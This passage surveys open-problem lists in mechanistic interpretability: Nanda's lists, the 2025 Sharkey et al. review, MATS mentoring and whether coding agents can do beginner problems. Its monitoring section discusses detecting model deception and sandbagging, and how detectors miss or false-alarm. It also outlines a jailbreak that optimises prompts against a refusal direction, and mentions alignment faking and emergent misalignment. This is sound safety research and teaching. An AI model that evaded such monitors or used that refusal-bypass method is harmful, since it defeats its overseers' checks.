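Researchers could respond by improving sparse autoencoders or looking for a different method. Sharkey and colleagues leave both options open, partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature and it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. They also grant that researchers can make progress with confused concepts. In the journal version, they argue that the field should explore very different approaches, such as decomposing a network's weights directly. Their leading example is a 2025 method by a team that included Sharkey, Bushnaq and Heimersheim. The argument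 for studying weights doesn't depend on who makes it, but some of the people recommending this direction were already working on it.

### How to check an explanation

Once researchers have an explanation of a component, they must find out whether it is true. Sharkey and colleagues write that people in the field have often presented hypotheses as conclusions, and give examples of explanations that looked convincing but later failed.

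The usual way to label a component is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. In a study of BERT, a language model from Google, people who did this for the same direction found very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. The method can also produce a plausible label for a random direction. Many of Nanda's problems on learned features begin with this exercise, although he told readers to test their guesses on new inputs.

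In another example, Chughtai, the review's second author, published an account with Nanda and Lawrence Chan of how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes modular addition. Two other teams later studied the same phenomenon and reached different interpretations, even though the correct answers to these tasks are known.

The test that Sharkey and colleagues propose is whether an explanation makes good predictions about the network. They list several forms of it, which make very different demands:

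- Predict when a component will activate on new inputs, or what will happen downstream if someone switches it off.
- Predict unusual failures. Quirke and Barez did this when they worked out from their one-layer network's mechanism that it would get long carries wrong.
- Build a replacement by hand. Researchers who studied curve detectors in an image network replaced them with simple parts that they had written themselves.
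- Run the method on a network whose mechanism is already known, for instance one that researchers have made by compiling a short program into weights.
- Use the explanation to achieve a practical goal, and do so better than people who ignore the network's internals.

Sharkey and colleagues report that fair comparisons on tasks that nobody has hand-picked are still uncommon, and that interpretability methods have not proved consistently useful in them. Without such comparisons, researchers may go on refining methods that work only on easy cases.

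Checking takes a lot of time, so the review also suggests that the field agree on a few networks to study in depth, as biologists did with fruit flies and mice. A good candidate would be open, take little compute to run, and be representative of other networks. Its training should be repeatable on public data, and there should be several copies trained from different random starting weights. The review's two examples, GPT-2 and the small networks that do modular addition, each meet only some of these conditions. The danger is that people may learn a great deal about one network and develop methods that fail on the systems they worry about.

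### Circuits and the streetlight

The review's critique of circuit discovery is the part most relevant to the newcomer lists. In circuit discovery, the procedure behind Wang and colleagues' work on indirect object identification, researchers choose a task, use patching to find the parts of the model that matter and test their guesses about each part's role. They then check that the circuit behaves like the full model (faithfulness), contains nothing unnecessary (minimality) and omits nothing important (completeness).

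Sharkey and colleagues identify weaknesses at almost every step. A person chooses the task, and the network may not process it as a single task. A circuit can also match the full model on average while being wrong on every prompt. For example, if the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, both average 3. Researchers have found large variation of this kind between prompts within one task.

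Another difficulty is that a search for components that improve performance overlooks backup heads and heads that push against the right answer. The appendix raises the question of how to tell true causal pathways from compensation such as the Hydra effect. Problem 2.19 on Nanda's list is a small case of the same question, and a careful answer would provide a method worth trying elsewhere.

Sharkey and colleagues also use the term "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who searches for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Researchers have mostly studied tasks that are easy to define and analyse, which gives a misleading idea of how well circuit discovery would work on an arbitrary task. Nanda had advised newcomers to pick tasks with a single-token answer and one natural wrong answer. This is good advice for a first project, but if many people follow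 it, the published results will over-represent the tasks on which these methods work. The review cites a 2023 attempt by Nanda and others as evidence that the methods work less well on less convenient tasks.

### How to monitor a model from the inside

Among the applications, the review gives most weight to detecting signs of dangerous reasoning in AI systems. Developers mainly test a model by watching what it does, which may not reveal that it is deceiving its users, deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or telling people what they want to hear. Other branches of machine learning already offer many ways to change a model's behaviour, but interpretability is perhaps the only one that aims to understand the mechanisms behind it. The review therefore suggests that interpretability researchers concentrate on problems where that understanding helps most.

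Some monitoring seems possible even with today's imperfect methods. For example, a feature might be active both when a model reads about deception and when it is deceiving someone. Such a feature is a poor explanation because it does not separate recognising deception from causing it, but it could still work as an alarm, since it would be active when the model was deceiving someone.

The drawback is false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a model holds a million conversations, deceives the user in 100 of them and discusses deception innocently (in thriller plots, say) in 10,000 others. A feature that fires on all of these would flag 10,100 conversations, about 1% of them real cases. This would cut the number of conversations to check by a factor of 99, but a single alarm would not be enough to justify action. The appendix therefore lists the distinction between recognising and causing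 deception as an open problem. Another is how to confirm that the chosen features cover every worrying pattern. Feature absorption makes this difficult, because a "deception" feature could fail to fire on one common kind of deception.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also covers mechanistic anomaly detection, which needs no labels. A monitor learns which mechanisms produce a model's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when unusual mechanisms produce its behaviour, even if the output looks ordinary. Nobody has to understand what each mechanism does, but the method does require separating one mechanism from the next, so it depends on solving the problem of how to split a network. Sparse autoencoders don't directly provide this split, because they identify active features, while mechanisms are in the weights.

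Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people attack it on purpose, in order to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A team that included Nanda found that chat models' refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in their activations. Let *r* be that direction and *x* the residual stream. Other researchers then searched for prompts that make

*r* · *x*

as small as possible, so that the model does not register the request as one to refuse. This may be cheaper than earlier attacks, which optimised a prompt against the whole model. A developer who can inspect the model's internals would have an advantage over users who cannot, and could cite a failed attack as evidence that the model is safe.

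### Control, prediction and discovery

The remaining applications range from current practice to distant hopes. Researchers already use steering, which adds a fixed vector for a concept to the activations while the model runs and shifts the model's behaviour towards that concept. Removing or editing knowledge is harder. ROME, the fact-editing method from the hackathon, has known flaws, and attempts to erase knowledge by changing activations have not worked as well as other techniques. Sharkey and colleagues suspect that researchers have yet to find the right components to change. If pieces of knowledge share large overlapping mechanisms, there may be no separate component to remove.

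Prediction is more ambitious. Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and confirm that none relates to, say, making biological weapons, an approach called enumerative safety. This only works if the list is complete. As long as autoencoders leave large errors, a dangerous ability could be in the part of the activations they fail to reconstruct. Mathematical proof is further off. One team proved limits on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, and found even that very difficult.

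In "microscope AI", scientists train a network on data from their own field, then study the network to identify patterns it has learned. Researchers have extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. According to the review, most interpretability research so far concerns only three families of model, so nobody knows how well the findings apply to other models.

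### Policy and the purpose of the field

The socio-technical part is the shortest, with 9 of the 61 numbered questions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools might help developers do both, for example by identifying which part of an input triggered a failure. They suggest the tools might also help explain automated decisions to the people affected, or find copyrighted works that a model has memorised. They accept that the field has produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice.

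The review discusses critics' objections at some length. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that when the aim is fairness or safety, focusing on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem. Others complain that interpretability researchers leave out comparisons with simpler methods and judge their own work generously. The review responds that an interpretability method can be useful even when a stronger method exists that nobody understands, and that a method that performs almost as well today may soon perform better. That response is reasonable for a young field, but it becomes weaker each year that interpretability methods stay behind.

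Another risk is that people will exaggerate the field's success. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against certain AI regulation by claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call this false. One of their last questions is how to communicate results so that others are less likely to misuse them.

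### What a newcomer would have to add

The review differs from the earlier lists in almost every practical respect.

| | Nanda's list, 2022 | Apollo's list, 2024 | Review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 339 rows in the tracker | 46 | 61 questions, 159 sub-questions |
| Who chose them | One person | A named proposer for each | 29 authors jointly |
| Difficulty ratings | Yes | No | No |
| Suggested model | Often | Sometimes | No |
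| Starter code | Often | No | No |
| Place to claim a problem | Yes | No | No |

Anyone who wants to work on a question from the appendix has to design the project first. Some questions, such as "What is interpretability?", don't suggest where to start. Others come close to being usable, such as "What lies in SDL reconstruction errors?" (SDL is sparse dictionary learning). On the second question, the body of the review reports that researchers can predict much of an autoencoder's error from the original activation with a simple linear formula, which would be impossible if the errors were random noise.

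The question covers every model, layer and kind of text, so the newcomer must first narrow it. GPT-2 Small and indirect object identification are a natural model and task because the circuit is known. The newcomer could study one activation vector, the residual stream at the final word just before layer 9. By then the S-Inhibition heads have written their signals, but the Name Mover heads have not yet read them. SAELens can supply a ready-made autoencoder for that position, and TransformerLens can swap one vector for another during a run.

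Next comes a hypothesis that could turn out false. Let *x* be the original vector, *x*′ the autoencoder's version and *e* the error, so that

*x* = *x*′ + *e*

The newcomer uses ordinary text to fit a linear formula that predicts *e* from *x*, and calls the prediction *ê*. Each of the 768 numbers in *ê* needs 769 coefficients, so 50,000 tokens are ample, and the newcomer should set other tokens aside to check the fit. One hypothesis is that the predictable part of the error contains the information about which name is repeated.

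The newcomer can test it by putting different vectors in place of *x* and measuring the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one:

| Vector put in place of *x* | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| *x*′ | How much the autoencoder loses on this task |
| *x*′ multiplied by a constant | Whether it merely makes every feature too weak |
| *x*′ + *ê* | Whether the predictable part of the error restores the loss |
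| *x*′ + a random vector as long as *ê* | Whether any addition of that size would have a similar effect |

A beginner could easily leave out the constant. An L1 penalty tends to make features weaker than they should be. If an autoencoder returned every vector at 90% of its proper length, *e* would be exactly 0.1*x*, and a linear formula would predict it perfectly. The beginner might conclude that the errors contain a lot of structure even though the autoencoder had missed no features. Multiplying *x*′ by 1/0.9 would remove the error and reveal the mistake.

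The project also needs a scale. As with activation patching, a score of 1 could mean the intact model's logit difference, about 3.56, and a score of 0 the logit difference when the newcomer replaces *x* with its average over prompts with three different names. Suppose *x*′ scored 0.6, the rescaled version 0.65, *x*′ + *ê* 0.95 and the random control 0.6. The predictable error would then contain most of the missing information, and the newcomer could next find out what kind of information it is. If *x*′ + *ê* also stayed near 0.6, the information would be in the remainder, and the newcomer could confirm this by adding only the remainder to *x*′.

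Finally, the researcher has to decide when to stop, because no single experiment can answer the rest of the sub-question, "Will the errors converge to zero with methodological progress?" A report on one layer and one task would be a modest and honest contribution, and would probably rate a B on Nanda's scale. Nearly everything that makes it a B, including the model, the measure, the control and the stopping point, came from outside the appendix.

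### The journal version and later work

In the journal version, Sharkey and colleagues added an overview figure and a table of the main methods and their known limitations. They also made the text more cautious. Besides calling for alternatives to sparse dictionary learning, they warn that complete reverse engineering of very large networks may never succeed. Even a correct way of splitting a network could produce parts too numerous or too complicated to use. They note that similar worries have led some neuroscientists to study how a brain learns instead of the mechanisms that learning produces.

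Readers should be able to find out whether reviewers asked for these changes by looking at the paper's page on OpenReview, the website that hosts such discussions. The journal version gives the page's address, and under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, all three reviews of a paper become public at least two weeks before the reviewers can submit their final recommendations.

The earlier version of the review lists as a problem that some features spread over several layers, which makes it hard to describe what causes what. The journal version credits circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, with progress on this. Two of those researchers, Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson, also co-wrote the review, so, as with SimpleStories, some of the people who described the problem also worked on it.

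Other work from 2025 and 2026 matches questions in the appendix. One question is how to measure the success of sparse dictionary learning, and Chanin gave a partial and discouraging answer by finding that two of SAEBench's measures are unreliable. Another is whether the field can establish standard benchmarks, which the BlackboxNLP shared task provided for locating circuits. But the 220 questions cover almost the whole field, so nearly any interpretability paper will match one. A similar subject is therefore even weaker evidence of influence here than it was for Nanda's much narrower problems.

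Citations need the same care, because researchers often cite a review in their opening paragraph to support a general remark, such as that the field has many unsolved problems, and would have done the same research without it. It would be better evidence if they named a question from the appendix as their starting point, as L and his co-authors did with problem 2.2. The review's questions are harder to identify by number than the problems in Nanda's list, because the numbering restarts under every heading. "Question 4" could be about the problems of sparse dictionary learning, probes for vague concepts, or AI systems that sabotage automated research.

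## Problem lists attached to a mentor

Anyone can take up a question from the 2025 review, but they have to find their own adviser. Some supervisors now publish a short list of research directions when they recruit trainees, select applicants partly by their work on a problem, and meet the successful ones weekly. The best-documented case is Nanda's group in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones.

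*MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* (Nanda, 2025) invited applications for the summer of 2025. It also listed the research areas Nanda found most promising, because he thought they might interest people who weren't applying. He posted it on 6 February 2025, about seven months after withdrawing his recommendation of the 2022 list. Its six headings are models that reason at length, sparse autoencoders, model diffing, sophisticated behaviour, practical usefulness and the field's basic assumptions. Unlike the 2022 list, it has no problem numbers, difficulty ratings or sign-up sheet, and no categories for toy language models, image models or reinforcement learning.

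### Models that reason before they answer

The first heading covers models that write a long chain of thought before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1. Nanda thought these models were very important and that researchers understood very little about them. Older methods such as activation patching also fit them badly, because patching usually examines one run of a network, which predicts one token. A chain of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 runs, and each run depends on tokens that the model sampled at random in earlier runs.

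He suggested starting with a small 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that developers had trained on r1's output. That is about the size he thought, in 2022, a free Colab notebook could handle. He wrote that larger models of the same kind would be better, but doubted that anyone needed the full r1. For test questions he proposed GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (hard multiple-choice questions), though he warned that both might be too easy.

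One of his questions needs little more than a loop. It asks how deterministic these models are: if a researcher keeps the first *K* lines of a chain of thought and has the model write the rest again, does the answer stay the same? The same experiment bears on another of his questions, which is whether a model that solves a hard problem was making steady progress or got lucky, with every line another roll of the dice. For each *K*, a newcomer can generate many continuations and record

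*p*(*K*) = correct continuations / all continuations from line *K*

If the model hits on the key idea by chance at line 40, *p* should stay low until then and jump. If it makes steady progress, *p* should climb gradually. Averaging over problems would hide the difference, because ten sudden jumps at ten different lines average out to a smooth climb. So the newcomer has to plot each problem separately, which takes many samples. When the true rate is 50%, 20 continuations give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and 100 give 5.

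Nanda guessed that o1 explores a tree of possible next steps and has habits such as stopping to say that something looks wrong and going back. He asked for evidence for or against this, and whether people can rely on reading the chain of thought to catch a model planning something harmful. A researcher could edit a step that seems essential and see whether the answer changes, or tell the model that someone is monitoring its reasoning and see whether it behaves just as badly but stops writing about it.

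One reader commented that almost anyone could get started on questions like these. That is true of the first experiment, which doesn't look inside the network. Nanda welcomed rigorous work of that sort because so few people had studied these models. Questions about the internals need more preparation. For example, he proposed applying sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama 3.1 8B to the version of that model trained on r1's output. He expected them to work better after some further training on the new model's activations.

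### The other five areas

Sparse autoencoders had dominated Nanda's earlier rounds, but he was now less excited about them and mostly wanted people to test their weaknesses. He noted, for example, that the automatic scores researchers use to judge whether a feature's description is accurate are worryingly high even for an untrained transformer with random weights. He suspected that the scores favor features that respond to one particular token, since such features are easy to describe and occur in any network.

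Model diffing means comparing a model before and after further training to find what changed. Nanda suggested starting with simple measurements, such as the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token:

*D* = Σ*w* *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability that the retrained model gives to the next token *w*, and *q*(*w*) is the probability that the original model gives it. *D* is zero where the models agree. If the original splits its probability evenly between two words and the retrained model gives one of them 90%, *D* is about 0.37. A newcomer can sort the tokens of a text by *D* to find where the retraining had the most effect, and so where to patch activations from one model into the other. He also recommended the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations together.

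Under sophisticated behaviour, he listed phenomena that bear directly on safety. For instance, Llama 405B sometimes pretends to share its trainers' aims when given certain prompts, and other models infer a user's age, education and social class with surprising accuracy. He warned beginners that the most interesting cases tend to be in the largest models, which are hard to run.

Under the heading on usefulness, Nanda asked for projects that beat ordinary methods, in a fair comparison, at a task that can be defined without mentioning interpretability. He welcomed simple tools such as probes. The last heading has the hardest questions, including whether superposition is real and whether networks represent some features nonlinearly. He admitted that he had no idea how to research a few of them.

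### A month of basics, then short projects

In September 2025 Nanda published a long guide for people who want to become interpretability researchers, whether or not they have a place on his programme. He divides the process into three stages. The first takes at most a month, or about 200 working hours. Learners write a small transformer and learn to code four techniques on a model like GPT-2 Small: activation patching, linear probes, using a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and reading the texts that most activate a feature. Direct logit attribution is now only "nice-to-have".

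He discourages people from spending the month on papers. One of his exercises is to have a chatbot write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then compute

*v* = mean activation on happy prompts − mean activation on sad prompts

and add *v* to the residual stream while GPT-2 Small writes. If another chatbot rates the results as happier, the learner has built a steering vector. The vector's strength matters a great deal, so the learner has to try several.

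The second stage lasts two to four weeks and consists of throwaway projects of one to five days each. That is shorter than the few days to two weeks he had allowed for an A problem in 2022, and learners don't have to publish anything. His list for this stage has seven suggestions:

| Starting point | What already exists | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | A method and data for finding the direction responsible | Repeat it on a new model, or try another concept |
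| Chains of thought | Methods for finding which sentences matter, and a website for exploring them | Apply them to new prompts or improve them |
| True and false statements | Published probes | Repeat them on a newer model and try to break them |
| Attribution graphs | A website that draws them for Gemma 2B, a small Google model | Form a hypothesis and test it another way |
| "Taboo" models | Models trained to hide a secret word | Find the word by as many methods as possible |
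| Emergent misalignment | Models that behave badly after narrow training | Explore |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Prompts on which the stated reasoning is misleading | Work out what is happening |

He names the skills each project practises instead of rating its difficulty. All seven come with a paper's method, a tool or a trained model, so they have more in common with the Othello-GPT problems than with most of the 2022 list. The taboo models also have an answer key, like Casper's puzzles.

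In the third stage, learners work in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, they decide whether to continue, and Nanda thinks they should usually move on. Someone who followed this rule with the 2022 list would have claimed several problems in the tracker and abandoned most of them, which Nanda would have considered good practice.

### Choosing a problem, and borrowing a mentor's judgement

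Nanda ranks research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Running an experiment gives feedback within minutes or hours, while feedback on ideas takes months. He therefore tells beginners to "cheat" on ideas by extending a published paper or taking a question from a mentor. He writes that they will not find the best project and that their first choice will probably be bad. He advises them to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and says they can drop the problem after two or three dead ends.

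He warns people who have moved past their first short, throwaway projects to avoid fads, topics that attract a lot of work for a year or so and yield some progress before their limitations become clear and researchers move on. His examples include small networks trained on arithmetic and similar tasks, and finding circuits by patching, as in the indirect object paper. Most of the problems people finished from his 2022 list fall into one of those two groups. He exempts the first projects because their purpose is to learn, so problem 2.19 would still do for a week's practice.

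The guide points to several newer lists but not the 2022 one. Nanda recommends the 2025 review, which he co-wrote, for seeing what is out there, but says readers shouldn't defer to it too much because its authors are opinionated and often wrote their own sections. He also links to a list of open problems about attribution graphs that he helped write, and in December he added a link to his team's latest research directions.

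Nanda thinks a good mentor makes everything easier, and when he began supervising he was surprised by how much difference one meeting a week made. A mentor supplies the first idea, presses the learner to abandon a failing project and looks for errors in the results. To practise judgement, Nanda suggests that a learner write down at least 20 ideas, privately rate each out of ten, then ask the mentor to rate them and explain any large differences. A published list could support only the comparison of ratings, because the learner can't ask why one problem has an asterisk and another doesn't.

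He advises people without a mentor to email a paper's first author instead of its best-known one, and to begin by asking for a conversation about the work. In 2022 he gave newcomers similar advice, pointing them towards PhD students.

### Places, hours and papers

Nanda's application is a short research project. In his August 2025 call, applicants had to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem, with up to two more hours for a summary. The application document included a long list of suggested problems, but applicants could choose their own. He was looking for a clear hypothesis with evidence for and against it, and said the ideal application would teach him something new.

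| Stage | Places | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Open to all | 12 to 20 hours on one problem |
| Exploration | About 32 | Three weeks part-time online, then a two-week sprint in pairs |
| Research | About 8 | Twelve weeks in person, writing a paper in pairs |

The call didn't include the number of applicants, so it doesn't show how hard it is to get in. Each pair in the last stage meets with Nanda for an hour and a half every week. Over 12 weeks that comes to 18 hours of scheduled supervision per paper, and four pairs take up six hours of his week. Once he had written the 2022 list, additional readers took none of his time, so he could offer it to everyone.

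He published unusually detailed results for a supervisor, though all the figures are his own. By August 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and he counted 15 papers at leading conferences. The four most recent cohorts had 33 members, including nine current or recent doctoral students in machine learning, seven undergraduates and five former software engineers. He writes in one place that all recent trainees have published at a leading conference as joint first authors, but in a footnote he writes "almost all" and adds that many of the papers were too recent to have finished peer review.

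Five of the eight trainees in the summer 2025 group had little or no experience in the field. Their success is better evidence about newcomers than anything in the tracker, but Nanda had chosen a larger group based on a research project, then picked the trainees from it based on a two-week sprint. They also had a stipend, a partner and Nanda's advice, so their success is weak evidence of what an unselected reader could do with the same list.

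The people he turned away are a better comparison. Eight to ten of those who left after the exploration stage that year wrote papers from their sprints with his help, and five found other mentors in the programme. If that stage had about 32 places, as later rounds did, about 24 people left after it, and at least a third of them wrote papers. The median participant rated the stage as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Like the responses to the survey after Apart's hackathon, these ratings came from people who had just finished something intense.

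MATS as a whole is much bigger. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, the cohort for which Nanda wrote his February list had 98 trainees and 57 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives planned numbers of 120 trainees and 100 mentors for the next summer. It also reports that about 80% of those who applied for a funded extension of six to twelve months in recent cohorts got one, and that Nanda has worked with about 60 people.

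### How closely the work followed the February list

Nanda's descriptions of his trainees' work allow a rough comparison of papers with directions, though he did not publish a table matching them. The closest match is on reasoning models. Halfway through the summer of 2025, some of his trainees were exploring new ways to interpret these models, and a paper by his former trainee Paul Bogdan and others uses a method very like the experiment with the first *K* lines. The researchers cut a chain of thought, have the model rewrite the second half, and see how the answers change. They also delete and regenerate particular kinds of sentence wherever they occur.

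Other trainees studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Nanda's team found that a model could have learned only the narrow behaviour, but that this solution was less efficient and less stable. The topic fits his heading on sophisticated behaviour but isn't one of the examples there. One trainee built a working model-diffing agent in a day, which fits the third heading but none of the questions under it.

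The trainees therefore followed the headings more closely than the individual questions. This is roughly what one would expect when the person who wrote the list also supervises them, because a supervisor can replace a question the same day it stops looking useful. The tracker's rows, by contrast, stayed unchanged for years.

Trainees' work sometimes influenced the lists too. The February list includes the question of how much better "Matryoshka" autoencoders are than ordinary ones, and Bart Bussmann, one of Nanda's trainees, had helped invent the Matryoshka type.

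### Lists from late 2025 and 2026

The list on attribution graphs is the closest thing to a successor to the 2022 format. An attribution graph replaces parts of a model with transcoders, so that the steps of a computation become features instead of heads and layers. The list appeared in 2025 alongside a description of follow-up work on the method by researchers from several organisations. A newcomer can draw and examine graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website, without writing any code. Nanda and his co-authors say they chose problems they were excited to see someone work on while trying to avoid another fad. Unlike the 2022 sequence, the list covers a single method, so it will become outdated quickly if researchers lose interest in that method.

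In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a broader set of directions. Some came from asking how interpretability could help with advanced AI and working back to a present-day problem, such as explaining why a model did something that looks misaligned, or building probes that catch seriously harmful actions. Others are settings that look useful under several theories of how interpretability could help. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the team's turn from reverse engineering whole models to work with testable practical goals.

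Public calls for trainees became less detailed. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) advertised Nanda's next round on a mailing list for discrete mathematicians, with the same numbers of places and a deadline of 23 December. It gives dates and links but no research questions. On MATS's page for that summer, Nanda's entry gives three examples: detecting deception, understanding why a model took a worrying action, and using interpretability to stop models from realising that they are being tested. These are closer to Apollo's one-line entries than to a problem with a notebook.

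Arthur Conmy, a former trainee of Nanda's who worked on copy suppression and automated circuit discovery, now supervises his own group. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, the three areas he considers promising are interpreting reasoning models, drawing out strange behaviour from ordinary models, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw for researchers to study. He also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda can't take on.

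Other mentors on the 2026 programme keep their lists private or have none. MATS describes a session at the start of the summer where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects to one large group of trainees. The trainees spend about a week trying some out, submit their preferences, and are assigned projects in the second week. One AI control mentor proposes several projects and also accepts trainees' own ideas, while a group building cybersecurity benchmarks assigns the direction.

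This arrangement is probably better for the trainees, who hear current ideas from the people who would supervise them and can test a project before committing to it. It's worse for everyone else, because a pitch is useful only to people in the session, while Nanda's February 2025 list was useful to a reader in a country with no interpretability researchers. Funding widens the gap. MATS's call for winter 2027 offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, whereas the 2022 list assumed readers would work in a free notebook.

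### Can coding agents do the beginner problems?

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs with little help, and short interpretability projects consist largely of short programs. No one seems to have published a study that tests an agent on a set of problems from these lists and judges the results as a supervisor would. The available evidence is testimony from supervisors, most of it from 2025.

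Nanda's account is the most detailed. He wrote in September 2025 that language models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, and told beginners that the models were better than them at interpretability. His trainees of early 2025 also struck him as much stronger than those of six months earlier, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better coding tools. That is one supervisor's impression, with no comparison group, and a more competitive application round could have had a similar effect. He also wrote that people could now build basic agents that solve auditing games, in which a team has to discover a goal hidden in a model. The models he had in mind are now more than a year old, and he expected his advice on them to go out of date quickly.

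He advises learners to write the code themselves when working through tutorials, using a chatbot only as a tutor, but to make an AI-assisted editor central to their work when doing research. He thought more independent agents such as Claude Code were tempting but bad for learning, and he preferred editors partly because they make it easier to read what the AI has written. He recommends that, before publishing, researchers rewrite by hand any key experiment that an AI mostly wrote, in case it contains an unnoticed mistake.

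Mentors and programmes differ on whether applicants may use AI. Nanda encouraged applicants to use it for code and prose, because he wanted to see how well they would work with their real tools, but said he would reject write-ups that read like careless AI output. MATS forbids applicants to its general programme to write any part of the application with a language model unless a test or form allows it, and may disqualify those who do. For the winter of 2027, MATS requires applicants for empirical research to take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they can apply to particular mentors.

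The old lists would be hard to use for a proper test of agents. The answers for sorting and addition have been on the web since 2023, so an agent might repeat a published explanation instead of finding one. GPT-5 could already describe most of the indirect object circuit. New networks with hidden properties, like the taboo models, would avoid this problem as long as nobody had published the secrets.

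The test would also have to examine the reasoning behind the output. In problem 2.19, an agent could load GPT-2 Small, ablate the early heads and draw a chart in minutes. If it took its averages from the wrong prompts, the chart could show a backup that doesn't exist, and a beginner might not notice. Nanda's guide describes this kind of error as one of the slowest things to learn to spot, and he expects deep engineering skill to be harder to automate than shallow skill. If he is right, agents will speed up the part of a beginner's project that was already quick, and someone who knows what to look for will still have to check the results.

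## Whether the lists steered what people worked on

A newcomer who takes a problem from a list might have chosen the same problem without it. For example, Nanda had already studied modular addition when he listed five-digit addition, which is an obvious extension. A list that doesn't change what people work on only records what was already popular. The difference matters to anyone who publishes a list, because an out-of-date list wastes the time of people who follow it.

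A list might steer people into mechanistic interpretability who would otherwise have entered another field, or it might change which problem newcomers choose.

### What the 2022 list took from existing research

Much of Nanda's list extended work that he or people close to him had just done. His interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, covers three of his papers, and each has a matching category on the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* analysed very small attention-only models, the subject of the toy language model problems. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* followed the sudden appearance of induction heads during training, and many of the training dynamics problems concern similar sudden changes. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* explained how a small network does modular addition, and the algorithmic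 category was modelled on that work.

The "circuits in the wild" problems started from Redwood's circuit paper, and the superposition problems from Anthropic's toy models. At least five of the nine categories therefore continued research from roughly the year before. Nanda acknowledged this in a talk with almost the same title as the list, *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where he asked his audience to treat what he said as a snapshot of some of the field's frontiers.

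The list recorded what was popular in late 2022, at least among the researchers Nanda knew. It could still have steered newcomers, since someone who had never read those papers could have found the topics through him.

### Testimony and credits

The most direct claim about take-up comes from a commenter on an open letter to the organisers of MATS, the training programme in which Nanda supervises. The commenter had the impression that participants' projects very often came from Nanda's list and that people often did them to build skill, but gave no count. The tracker can't be used to check this, because people who do a project for practice have little reason to report it. Someone replied that the argument depends on the listed problems being easier than looking for observations that would test general theories of neural networks, and was not sure that anyone had checked whether they are.

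Lawrence Chan, who worked with Nanda on the modular addition paper, made a larger claim in 2023. He thought a key reason for mechanistic interpretability's popularity was the abundance of project ideas and introductory material from Nanda, Callum McDougall and others. In his view, research on deceptive AI and on testing models for dangerous abilities had no comparable list. His claim is about which field people chose, and he was well placed to compare several. However, he credits the tutorials as well as the problems. Nanda had also written the standard library, and he went on to mentor about 50 people in four years, according to the host of a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. The host said seven of them were now doing important work at leading AI companies. Nobody can separate the effect of the list from the effect of Nanda's other work.

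In his *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, Nanda told people with a weekend to spare to skim his list, find a problem they liked and start working on it. He thought they could make progress on any problem rated A and perhaps on one rated B. When a forum user asked for the simplest unsolved problem in AI alignment, one person recommended Nanda's list but admitted to not having read it closely.

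Fewer people say in print that they followed the advice. Jain names the list as the source of his question about uneven sparsity, and L and colleagues cite problem 2.2 by number in their hackathon report. SimpleStories credits Apollo's list, although people behind the original idea co-wrote it. Jain's case is the best evidence of steering, because he wanted to enter the field and had not known how. L and his co-authors had already signed up for an interpretability hackathon, so the list could presumably have changed only which interpretability problem they worked on that weekend.

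### What the clustering shows

Ten of the 18 rows with recorded work in the first part of the sheet are algorithmic problems. This would be expected if people followed Nanda's advice to start with easy problems, but also if they ignored it and picked whatever they could finish, since problems about small networks with known answers are easier to finish on any list.

Two details favour the second explanation. The forum scores on the index page for *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* roughly indicate which posts readers liked. The post on toy language models scored 40, compared with 33 for algorithmic problems and 16 for circuits in the wild, but it covers the only one of the three categories with no recorded work. Readers' interest in a topic evidently didn't lead them to complete projects on it.

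In the quickstart guide, Nanda suggested the problems on learned features to people who wanted a project with little coding. If his recommendations strongly affected what people did, this category should have recorded work, especially as it has more A problems than any other. Kunvar's copy of the tracker lists no work on these problems. People may have tried them, since many leave nothing to submit, but the tracker doesn't support the idea that Nanda's recommendations determined which results appeared.

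### The turn to sparse autoencoders

Nanda's list doesn't discuss sparse autoencoders, yet within two years they had become a main focus of the field. If the list had strongly influenced what researchers worked on, this shift should have been slower or smaller.

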